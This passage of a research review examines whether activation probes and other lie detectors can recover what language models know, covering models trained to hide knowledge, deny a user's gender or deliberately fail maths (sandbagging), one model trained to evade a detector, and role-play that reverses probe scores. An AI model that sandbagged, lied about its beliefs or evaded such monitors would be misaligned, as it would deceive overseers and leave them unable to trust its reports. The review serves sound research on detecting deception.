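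It is also unclear how much the models use the directions that transfer best. When Mallen and colleagues reversed the activations along probe directions, the directions found by difference in means changed the answers much more than those found by logistic regression, but the effects were relatively small in the middle layers. They suggest that later layers may not process the resulting unusual activations well.

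### Picking the right answer from a list

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, also found the right answer in middle layers, using multiple-choice questions. The method adapts a forensic test that presents a suspect with a true detail of the crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one:

1. Take questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything.
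2. Record the activation at the last token of each answer option.
3. For each question, subtract the average activation of the wrong options from that of the right one, and average the results over all questions.
4. On a new question, choose the option that lies furthest along this direction.

| Condition | Accuracy | Accuracy on questions the model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed to answer wrongly (eight models) | 70–87% | 28–40% |
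| Trained to fail unless a trigger is present | 85% | 30% |
| Locked by a password (trained by other researchers) | 93% | about 30% |
| After unlearning, which is meant to remove the knowledge | 39% | 35% |

On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy when the model was told to answer wrongly peaked at 85% at layer 24 of 43, compared with 25% for guessing. Near the output, it fell back towards the level for unknown questions.

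When a question has only two options, a probe can find the true answer by reading the model's false answer and choosing the other one. A probe on a two-choice task scored 98.5% this way, but its accuracy fell to chance when Dingeto fitted it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The multiple-choice method still worked, because having more than two options prevents the probe from finding the true answer by elimination.

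This method detects which option the model treats as correct. A high score doesn't show that the model knows it is hiding something. If the score is low, the method can't tell whether training removed the knowledge or the model never had it. Dingeto also trained a model to evade the method, which lowered the method's accuracy to its level on questions the model doesn't know, even though the model could still answer correctly. Several of the other trained models come from a single training run.

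### Has training changed the belief or only the answer?

A model trained to answer that the sky is green might still represent the sky as blue. It might instead have come to represent the sky as green, or have learned to produce "green" after this question without using anything it represents about the sky. The output is the same in all three cases, but a lie detector should flag only the first.

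*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model trained to err when a trigger appears may know that its answer is false, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Bob's name could change the right answer in this way, because several of Mallen and colleagues' prompts ask what Bob thinks, for instance whether he thinks a city is in the Northern Hemisphere. If Bob is reliably wrong, his wrong answer is the accurate reply to that question, and the model isn't lying when it gives it. The middle-layer probes still picked out the fact about the city, which is encouraging evidence that probes can recover facts from a model, but weaker evidence that they can catch lies.

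Both studies check that the model can answer correctly in one setting, but neither check shows that it represents its wrong answer as false in the other. Mallen and colleagues' models answer correctly for Alice, so the training didn't erase the knowledge. Dingeto counts a question as known only if the original model answers it correctly with the options in every rotated order, which rules out most lucky guesses.

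*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of openly available trained models and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. For some families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. The researchers who trained one set to underperform on tests wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

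Wrong labels limit how high any detector can score. If 40% of the replies that researchers label as lies aren't lies, a perfect detector will flag only 60% of the supposed lies and none of the honest replies. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies, will be 80%. A low score may therefore come from the detector or from the labels.

This affects *Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection of prompted and trained lies by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues. According to Cooney and colleagues, an activation probe and a detector based on answer probabilities both had balanced accuracy near chance in many of its settings. Kretschmar and colleagues checked their models' beliefs, but Cooney and colleagues found those checks insufficient. In one part of the collection, a model supposedly gives wrong answers to avoid helping with something harmful. An automated check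 of that part disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled honest.

### Models that write down what they deny

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to train models whose beliefs they could check. They used two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, which write out their reasoning before replying, and produced 13 models with seven kinds of hidden behaviour between them. In one kind, the model believes the user is female and adapts its replies accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. In another, it deliberately fails maths questions in English, and in a third, it invents academic citations on AI safety.

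The researchers kept a lie for testing only if the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief that its reply denied. Because they had trained the models on examples of such reasoning, the text might not reflect what the models compute. So they also tested whether two of the beliefs affected behaviour on new kinds of question, such as a translation into French where the verb depends on the speaker's gender. The models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases for the older version of Qwen and 78% for the newer one. A model from *Liars' Bench* with a similar secret did so in 49%. The models that fail maths on purpose reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. These figures need not reach 100%, because a model can often give a sensible reply without using the belief.

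They compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe reads activations across the model's reply, after fitting on true and false facts with instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- The "did you lie" probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 unrelated yes-no questions and uses the probabilities of the answers rather than activations.
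- A second language model reads the reasoning and the reply and judges whether the first model lied.

All four detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt asked for the lies. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between a detector's balanced accuracy and a general capability score was between 0.41 and 0.71. The accuracy of the three detectors that don't read the reasoning dropped sharply on models trained to answer against what they know. The table compares these results with those for prompted lies from the same base models.

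| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge that reads the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that their check favours this judge, since they had removed every lie that didn't show up in the reasoning. This kind of bias is hard to avoid, because researchers can only include lies they already have some way of detecting. *Telling FIBS* (2026) also filters lies with a monitor that reads the reasoning, so it has the same bias.

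The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 in the table shows that its signal weakened but didn't disappear. Its balanced accuracy was still near chance because the threshold, set so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary replies, didn't suit these conversations. The probe had also had an earlier threshold problem. Cooney and colleagues traced a discrepancy in the original code, and correcting it lowered the share of role-playing lies that the probe caught from 96% to 73%.

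Mislabelled lies are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the checks are imperfect, but a good detector would score near chance only if almost none of the supposed lies were real. The reasoning and the tests on new questions make that hard to believe.

### Why some probes succeeded and others failed

Mallen and colleagues had an easier task because they tested each probe on the same kind of question they had fitted it on, and the probe had to recover a fact about a sum or a city. Cooney and colleagues fitted their probes on general facts and city locations, then tested them on a model's denials about itself. Poor transfer between tasks could account for much of the difference in results, even if training changed nothing about how models represent truth.

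Cooney and colleagues tested this by giving the instructions behind the gender secret to a Qwen model that hadn't been trained to keep it. The Apollo probe was at chance with the instructions alone, so it fails on this kind of lie whether or not the model was trained to tell it. The "did you lie" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 with the instructions, and its accuracy dropped only on the trained models, so the drop was probably caused by the training and not by the new subject.

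A model trained to deny a fact may come to represent the denial as the appropriate reply while still representing the fact itself. A probe for the fact might then work where a probe for lying fails. Neither study can confirm this, because Cooney and colleagues did not fit probes to the hidden facts, and Mallen and colleagues did not ask their models whether they had lied. The trained models in *Did you lie?* come from two closely related base models, so it's unknown whether trained lies, like prompted ones, become easier to detect as models become more capable.

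### True statements that mislead

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because true statements can mislead. In a US court case, an examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, and he replied that his company had had one for about six months. That was true, but he had also had personal Swiss accounts. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested how truth probes respond to true but misleading replies like this.

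Berger wrote questions with three possible replies each: an honest one, a lie, and a misleading one that isn't false. For example, the misleading reply to a question about what a hippopotamus eats is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When prompted with two examples and told to deceive without lying, Gemma chose the misleading reply for 74 of 97 questions, Llama for 67, and Mistral for 22.

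Berger then fitted probes on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, presented either alone or as answers to questions in a short dialogue. The table shows how often each probe classified the three kinds of reply as false.

| Model | Fitting data | Lies | Misleading replies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
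| Mistral 7B | Statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |

The probes fitted on statements detected lies significantly more often than misleading replies, as Berger had predicted. This gap is more a limitation of lie detection than an error in the probes, because a probe that read only truth should be no more likely to flag a misleading true statement than an honest one.

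The probes flagged these statements surprisingly often, and the dialogue probes did so more than the others. Berger suggests that they may have been detecting deceptiveness. They may also have learned whether a reply correctly answers the question, since the true statements in their fitting data were exactly the ones that did. A remark about predators doesn't answer a question about the hippopotamus's diet, so such a probe would flag it even if nobody meant to mislead. Testing the probes on irrelevant but harmless replies would distinguish between these explanations.

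Berger supplied all the replies in the probe experiment, so the models weren't trying to deceive anyone when the probes read their activations. Berger acknowledges that even in the first experiment, the models may only have been following instructions or playing a role. Berger proposes probing both for what a model represents as true and for what it represents its listener as believing. A detector could then look for replies that the model represents as likely to leave the listener with a false belief, whether or not the replies are false.

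## Role-play and long conversations

A model can start giving wrong answers without any retraining, for example when it is prompted to play a character or when a long conversation leads it into a role that nobody asked for. A probe's scores might then keep tracking the facts or start tracking the role. Lampinen and colleagues found that these scores can reverse on the topic under discussion, while a study of historical characters found much smaller shifts.

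### Measuring a reversal

Lampinen and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 27-billion-parameter chat version of Google's Gemma 3. They had a language model write yes-no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer, so "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often. The generic questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and facts about the model, such as whether it is a language model. They fitted a logistic regression on 90% of these and held out the rest.

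Because the probe reads a supplied "Yes" or "No", each question has two scores, one for the factual answer and one for the non-factual answer. The margin score subtracts the second from the first and adds up the results:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the non-factual one. The table shows one question in three invented situations.

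| Situation | Factual answer | Non-factual answer | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the conversation | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Both scores fall by 4 | −2 | −5 | 3 |
| The scores swap | −1 | 2 | −3 |

In the second row, a probe with its threshold at zero would classify both answers as non-factual, but the margin hasn't changed because it only measures which answer scores higher and by how much.

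The opposite-day instruction alone reduced the margin substantially, and the reversed examples then made it negative. An ethics direction, fitted on questions about right and wrong, also reversed. For their main conversation experiments, Lampinen and colleagues used the factuality direction they had refitted with opposite-day questions.

### Consciousness and chakras

They then replayed two finished conversations to Gemma as though it had written the replies. In one, taken from earlier research by Shanahan and Singler, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. At several points they tested the generic questions and a separate set about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

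The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. The margin for topic questions became negative in both, so the answers labelled non-factual scored higher than the factual ones. Adding opposite day to the fitting data didn't prevent this, and a direction fitted without it behaved much the same way.

The choice of layer may explain part of the stability on generic questions, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer where the direction worked best on held-out generic questions, including after these conversations. But the contrast with the topic questions appeared at every layer where the probe could reliably read factuality, from around layer 24 onwards, so the choice of layer can't explain the reversal.

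Consciousness is an awkward subject for a truth test because a denial of qualia is labeled factual, which some people would dispute. Also, "you" could refer to the character in the conversation instead of the model, in which case "Yes" is right if the character is conscious. Lampinen and colleagues used the chakras conversation partly because its answers should be less ambiguous, and the margin reversed there as well.

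### Replies, arguments and stories

Gemma hadn't written either conversation, so Lampinen and colleagues also had it write its own replies while they repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation as closely as they could. The margin reversed in a similar way, so a probe would have this problem both when a model reads a transcript and when it takes part in the conversation.

Another script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin moved back and forth as Gemma took each side. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge, and the quick switching makes a lasting change unlikely.

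They also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user says the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticizes its earlier replies. The margin on chakras partly recovered but didn't become clearly positive. Surprisingly, the margin on generic questions shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

Stories moved the margin much less than the conversations did. It barely moved after Gemma "wrote" a story about a civilization inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after a story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious. The content of the text therefore matters less than whether the model itself has spoken for the view. But there were only two stories and a handful of conversations, so other differences between them could also matter.

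The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues note that the smallest model may be worse at using a long context. Size alone is unlikely to fix this problem, and within this family the reversals were stronger in larger models.

CCS was no more robust than logistic regression. Of 100 CCS fits, 70 classified held-out generic questions with at least 90% accuracy in an empty prompt. After a conversation, many of those 70 did worse than chance on the topic questions, and often on generic ones too.

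### What the model answers

All the results above come from supplied answers. The next table shows how often Gemma's own answers were correct, which is a separate measurement.

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
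| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The probe's scores reversed where Gemma's answers changed. Gemma still answered general factual questions correctly but mostly gave the non-factual answer on the topic of the conversation. So, unlike some probes of models retrained to give wrong answers, this one did not find the correct answer in the activations when the output was wrong. A lie detector built on this direction would tend to classify the false answers about chakras as true.

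Gemma got nearly all the general facts wrong on opposite day, yet Lampinen and colleagues could still fit a direction that scored the factual answers higher. The activations therefore contain information other than the model's next answer. But a direction that scores factual answers higher despite the reversal in one kind of prompt can score them lower in another.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering, adding a direction to the activations to change the output. They fitted a new direction at the token before the answer, where it predicted whether "Yes" or "No" was correct. In an empty prompt, adding this direction pushed the model towards "Yes". After the chakras conversation, adding it pushed the model towards "No" on questions about chakras. On questions about consciousness, its effect was similar in an empty prompt and after the consciousness conversation. Because this direction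 was fitted at a different position, the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the direction that reversed.

### Darwin and the luminiferous aether

Historical characters offer a cleaner test, because historians know a good deal about what people of the time got wrong. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed. Darwin's include the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They compared these "era-believed" statements with 120 "era-false" ones, which are false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

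A probe that reads truth should treat the two groups alike. If it reads what the character would say, the era-believed statements should score much higher once the model is in character. The probe was a logistic regression fitted on Marks and Tegmark's statements, and the main model was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Sturgeon and colleagues put the model in character in four ways:

- a system prompt that described the character, the era and the limits of the character's knowledge
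- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the character's name
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- open character training, which trains the model on replies that follow a written description of the character and then on self-descriptions in character

With either the system prompt or ordinary fine-tuning, the model played the role, giving the character's name, birthplace and other details in at least 98% of its replies to identity questions. With 32 biographical questions and answers, it did so only half the time.

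Sturgeon and colleagues measured the protection gap, which is the change in the average score of era-believed statements minus the change for era-false ones. In the probe's raw units, the gap was 0.86 with the system prompt and 0.93 after ordinary fine-tuning, and it was positive for all 15 characters. Being in character usually lowered both groups' scores, and the gap is positive because the scores of era-believed statements fell less.

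The shifts are small on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score of statements believed at the time but now known to be false by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that were accepted then and are still true scored 0.86. So after fine-tuning, statements about the aether still scored much lower than ordinary facts, even though the model could talk about the aether fluently as Darwin.

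Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. They also tested how committed each model was to false claims. In one test, they presented a claim as the model's own and challenged it. In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

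| Training | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in character | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment moved falsehoods that deny or praise historical atrocities by 0.28 towards the true end of the scale. This is far more than the shift from ordinary fine-tuning, but the two shifts were measured on different statements. Some of the statements about atrocities praise dictators as great leaders, which is partly a value judgement, so a change in how the model represents them may not be a change in how it represents facts.

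Open character training raised era-believed statements relative to era-false ones by 0.12 to 0.20, depending on the layer. It also changed the truth direction, which had an average cosine of only 0.40 with the original. Modern truths that the character's era rejected scored lower on a probe refitted to the new activations, but the original probe did not confirm that result. When a direction moves this much, it is hard to tell whether the model represents a statement differently or the probe is measuring something different.

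A statement's probe score was only loosely related to whether the model defended it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below the mean and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above it.

### Is endorsement a separate direction?

Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a second probe to tell era-believed statements from era-false ones, to check whether the truth probe was only detecting what the character would say. The second probe was 95.2% accurate, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction, so the two are almost at right angles. The truth probe also gave the two groups similar scores, −1.10 for era-believed and −0.97 for era-false, compared with 0.41 for statements true in both periods.

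The similar scores are better evidence than the cosine, because two probes' scores can overlap strongly even when their cosine is low, as Ying and colleagues showed. It is unclear whether the second probe reads endorsement. The instructions for writing the statements asked for superseded theories in one group and included invented historical events in the other, so the probe could have learned that difference in content. A classifier given only the words, like Garg's, would show how much of the 95.2% requires a language model.

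The controls raise a similar question about the protection gap. In Llama, biographical facts about other characters produced a gap of 0.67, compared with 0.88 for facts about the right character, so most of the effect did not depend on who the character was. But these figures come from layer 30, and Sturgeon and colleagues had fitted the probe on plain text. It did no better than chance on chat-formatted text between layers 24 and 30. The evidence from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 is cleaner because the probe transferred well to chat format at the layer they used. There, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap.

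### Why one study found a reversal and the other didn't

Both studies found that role-play leaves generic knowledge mostly intact and that the changes are concentrated in subjects connected to the role. Both also describe a model as performing a prompted role without changing what it knows. But if so, the probe's readings changed with the performance in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations and mostly did not in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments.

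One likely reason is that, by the end of the chakras conversation, the text already contained many claims about chakras in the model's own voice. A prompt that describes Darwin doesn't mention the aether, so the model has to infer his view of it. Lampinen and colleagues' weak results for stories also fit this explanation, since a story makes the pretence explicit, much as a system prompt does.

The measurements also differ. Lampinen and colleagues compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question and read the answer in the model's turn. Sturgeon and colleagues compared two groups of false statements in the user's turn. They report that moving the statements to the model's turn didn't significantly change their results, so position alone probably isn't the explanation. But they didn't compare a modern truth with Darwin's opposing belief on the same question, which is the kind of comparison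 that reversed for chakras.

Researchers could combine the two designs by giving the model Darwin's system prompt, asking whether the aether transmits light, and calculating the margin between "Yes" and "No". They could then have the model argue for the aether as Darwin over several turns and calculate the margin again. If the margin reversed only after the argument, the reversal would come from what the model had said rather than from the character.

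### How a single sentence changes the score

A probe's score can change even without role-play or a long conversation. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed premises before a claim and measured how much the claim's score changed. One of their science questions is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there. The claim is that a particular answer, such as June, is correct.

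Researchers fitted a logistic regression probe on Llama 2 7B without premises, then tested it with premises. Each premise appeared as a quotation labeled correct or incorrect in the text. Without premises, the average score was 0.50.

| What the text says about the premises | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| They are correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| They are incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The premises moved the probe's scores in the right direction, even though its training data contained none. If the model treated whatever the text said as true, its confidence in the right answer should not rise when the text rejects the premises. The probe's scores for right answers still stayed above 0.50 in that case, perhaps because the model relied partly on its own evaluation of the premises, or because their wording alone was enough to keep the scores that high.

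This probe's scores also changed when Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated sentences, on average by about as much as with the real premises. For a probe fitted with premises present, the effect was a little over half as large. They found no layer where a probe was both accurate and unaffected by the premises, so choosing a different layer doesn't solve the problem.

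Instruction training seems to make models rely more on what the text says is true. In later layers, the instruction-trained version of OLMo 7B responded more strongly than the base version to whether the text called a premise correct. If this holds for other models, a chat model may be more likely to treat earlier assertions, including its own, as given.

Schouten and colleagues also moved the activations of affirmed premises in Llama 2 13B towards the false end of the direction. Claims that followed from the premises then scored lower, by at most about ten percentage points, and claims that contradicted the premises scored higher. The model therefore seems to use a premise's position on the direction when it represents later claims.

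Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, report that context also changes the direction itself. For each statement, they told a model to support it in one prompt and refute it in another, then subtracted the activations to get a "truth vector". They measured the angle between the vectors with and without context in four models. The two vectors were almost at right angles in early layers and closest in direction in the middle layers. The angle was larger when the context contradicted what a model had learned than when it agreed.

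However, the angle doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. The label only determines which activation comes first in the subtraction, and swapping the order reverses both vectors, so the angle between them stays the same. The result shows how context changes a model's preparation to support or refute a statement and is only indirect evidence about truth.

### Why predicting text could produce a truth direction

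Language models learn by predicting the next token, so they may develop a truth direction that responds to earlier text because that text helps with prediction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, "the Earth is flat" becomes a more likely continuation.

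They tested the idea with sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. A true sequence might be "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In a false sequence, both attributes are random. Before the last token, only the first pair shows whether the sequence is true or false.

Suppose 80% of sequences are true and there are a great many possible attributes. A model that ignores the first pair should give "Tokyo" a probability of about 0.8 every time. A model that checks it can give nearly 1 after "France, Paris" and nearly 0 after "France, Rome". If a share $\rho$ of the sequences are true, the average saving in prediction error is

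$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is about 0.72 bits when 80% of sequences are true. It peaks at 1 bit when half are true and drops to 0.08 bits when 99% are.

In the simplest version, a transformer with one layer does the checking as follows:

1. When it processes "France", the layer adds the attribute it has memorized, "Paris", and subtracts "France".
2. When it processes the stated attribute, it does the reverse. "Paris" contributes "France" minus "Paris", and "Rome" contributes "Italy" minus "Rome".
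3. A later token attends equally to both and combines the contributions.
4. A normalization step divides the resulting vector by its length.

The contributions cancel if the claim is correct and leave four separate pieces if it is wrong. Suppose each piece has length 1 and the rest of the vector, at right angles to them, also has length 1.

| Claim | Sum of the contributions | Length of the whole vector | Length of the rest after normalization |
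|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| France, Rome | Paris − France + Italy − Rome | $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ | 0.45 |

The rest of the vector includes a part that records the token's position, which is the same for every claim. After normalization, that part is larger for correct claims than for incorrect ones, so a linear probe can tell correct claims from incorrect ones. The rest also includes the model's prediction for the next subject, and shrinking it makes the model less confident in "Tokyo". Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalization, this model has no linear direction that separates correct from incorrect claims at the first attribute.

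### Facts first, truth later

A one-layer model learned in two phases when all its weights were trained on data with 512 subjects and 99% true sequences. It memorized the attributes within about 1,000 batches, and at that point it gave the memorized attribute a probability near 1 at the end of every sequence, including the false ones. A probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. Around the same time, the model became less confident in the memorized attribute when the first claim was false.

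The order makes sense because a model can't check a claim against a fact it hasn't learned. The delay also fits the model's small gain, which averages only 0.08 bits when 99% of sequences are true. When every sequence was true, the separation never appeared in the fully trained model. Small transformers with two to nine layers went through the same phases on pairs of sentences about real facts, where both sentences were true or both were false.

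The evidence for large models is more indirect. Llama 3 8B gave the correct last word of a sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a truth direction to its activations at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. The hypothesis predicts this, but a model that had only learned to copy a pattern of wrong answers would also become less likely to give the right one.

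Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for clusters of falsehood in real text. In 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked 2.1% of events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. But the annotators were labeling whether an event happened according to the article. If an article accurately reports that a planned strike did not take place, the strike is marked false, so the clusters may come from articles about things that didn't happen rather than from unreliable writers.

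### Truth or the reliability of the speaker

In the toy data, the first claim is correct whenever the source is reliable and almost never otherwise. A feature for whether the claim matches what the model memorized and a feature for whether the source is reliable therefore have nearly identical labels, like the secret bit and the prescribed answer in Jayabahu's ally trials. The probe's position also matters. The model has a claim to check at "Paris", but the second claim is still incomplete at "Japan", so a signal there can only reflect the earlier text and what to expect next. "Truth" in this model means agreement with the most frequent attribute, so a misconception that dominated the training text would count as true.

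Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, give some evidence that the kind of speaker is a useful signal in larger models. They had Llama 3.2 3B reply as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. The characters differed most along a direction that separated the deceptive ones from the honest ones. This direction also worked to some extent on deception datasets it had not been fitted on. This suggests that a deception probe could partly detect a type of speaker, but Mahadik and Skapars did not test whether probes for factual truth do the same.

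General reliability can't explain the chakra result, though. If the probe read only how reliable the speaker had been, both "Yes" and "No" should have scored lower after the conversation, with about the same margin between them. Instead, the wrong answers scored higher than the right ones. If an unreliable speaker made every wrong answer more expected, the general facts should have reversed too, and they didn't. The consciousness conversation does show some sign of a reliability effect, because both answers to a question tended to score as less factual, but their order also reversed.

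The intervention by Schouten and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Making a premise look false lowered the scores of claims it supported and raised the scores of claims it contradicted, whereas a loss of trust in the speaker should affect both kinds of claim alike. Their score can't show whether trust also fell, because it is the probe's output for "correct" minus its output for "incorrect", and an equal drop in both cancels out.

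These results fit better with a feature that represents whether a claim agrees with what the conversation has established on that subject. In an empty prompt, the model has only what it learned in training, so the feature would match the facts. After many turns in favour of chakras, it would match the speaker's position. Farquhar and colleagues' probes that gave Alice's answers may have detected a similar feature, though whether a role's view can count as the model's belief is a separate question.

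A direct test would have a speaker who has been wrong about several subjects say something true about a new one, and a speaker who has been right say something false. The probe should score each statement separately, because the difference between the scores wouldn't show whether both had dropped. If the probe reads the speaker's reliability, the unreliable speaker's true statement would get the lower score. It would get the higher score if the probe reads either truth or agreement with the conversation, because neither speaker has yet taken a position on the new subject. To distinguish truth from agreement, the unreliable speaker would also have to say something true that contradicts an earlier claim.

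## Conceptual arguments about what makes a direction the model's own belief

Researchers could compare reliable and unreliable speakers to test whether a probe tracks truth or agreement with a conversation, but only on claims they can check. When they can't check a claim, or are wrong about it, they need another reason to think a direction represents the model's own belief. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what that reason could be, and about whether language models have beliefs at all.

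### A reporter that gives people's opinion

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted footage and choose the plans that look good. Some plans might produce good footage even though the diamond is gone, for instance because a thief has tampered with the camera. To predict that footage, the predictor has to represent the tampering. So Christiano and colleagues consider training a second network, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal computation.

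They describe two reporters that this training might produce. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the plan. The table shows how each reporter answers when asked whether the diamond is still in the vault.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
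|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | no | no | no |
| A thief tapes a crooked photo over the lens and takes it | Obviously a photo | no | no | no |
| A thief feeds the camera a perfect fake and takes it | The diamond | no reliable label | no | yes |

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can reliably label only the cases they understand.
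2. On those cases, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers.
3. Training judges a reporter by how well its answers match the labels.
4. Therefore the labels give training no reason to prefer the direct translator.

If people make mistakes in labelling, the wrong reporter fits the labels better. Suppose they label 1,000 cases and a convincing fake fools them in 10. The direct translator disagrees with the labels on those 10, while the human simulator matches all 1,000.

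The conclusion is only that training might produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so one plausible failure is enough for them to reject a method. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on. Training could also reward something besides matching the labels, but that is hard to get right. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, where the three worked, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could earn this reward without giving better-informed answers, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations that fit the footage.

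The argument applies to a linear truth probe only if the model already represents people's opinion. A reporter can be a large network that does its own reasoning, but a linear probe only reads a direction that is already in the activations. A model trained on human writing plausibly does represent people's opinion, but a probe won't necessarily learn that instead of the truth. Most of Mallen and colleagues' supervised probes followed the truth on Bob's prompts, although the labels from Alice's prompts didn't require it.

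### What accuracy and coherence leave open

Levinstein and Herrmann raise a similar problem for ordinary factual statements. Someone building a labelled dataset has to leave out claims such as "France is hexagonal", or that a higher minimum wage increases unemployment, because people dispute the right label. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A supervised probe learns to predict labels, and people can label only settled claims.
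2. Among settled claims, the true ones are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to scientists, while the false ones are not.
3. Therefore a high score on settled claims doesn't show which of these properties the probe reads.

| Claim | True | Commonly believed | True and commonly believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled truth | yes | yes | yes |
| Obvious falsehood | no | no | no |
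| Obscure truth | yes | no | no |
| Popular misconception | no | yes | no |

Datasets usually include only the first two rows. Researchers can rule out that the probe reads popular opinion by adding some obscure truths and some misconceptions that experts have since corrected. But they can't add claims that experts have wrong, so the probe could still be reading expert opinion.

Rules of logic need no labels, so they can cover disputed claims too. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that these rules don't isolate truth either. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$ of it,

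$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1$$

If $P$ is "commonly believed", a probe could give a statement $x$ the probability that $x$ is true and commonly believed, and give its negation the probability that $x$ is false or not commonly believed. The probe would be perfectly consistent because these probabilities sum to 1.

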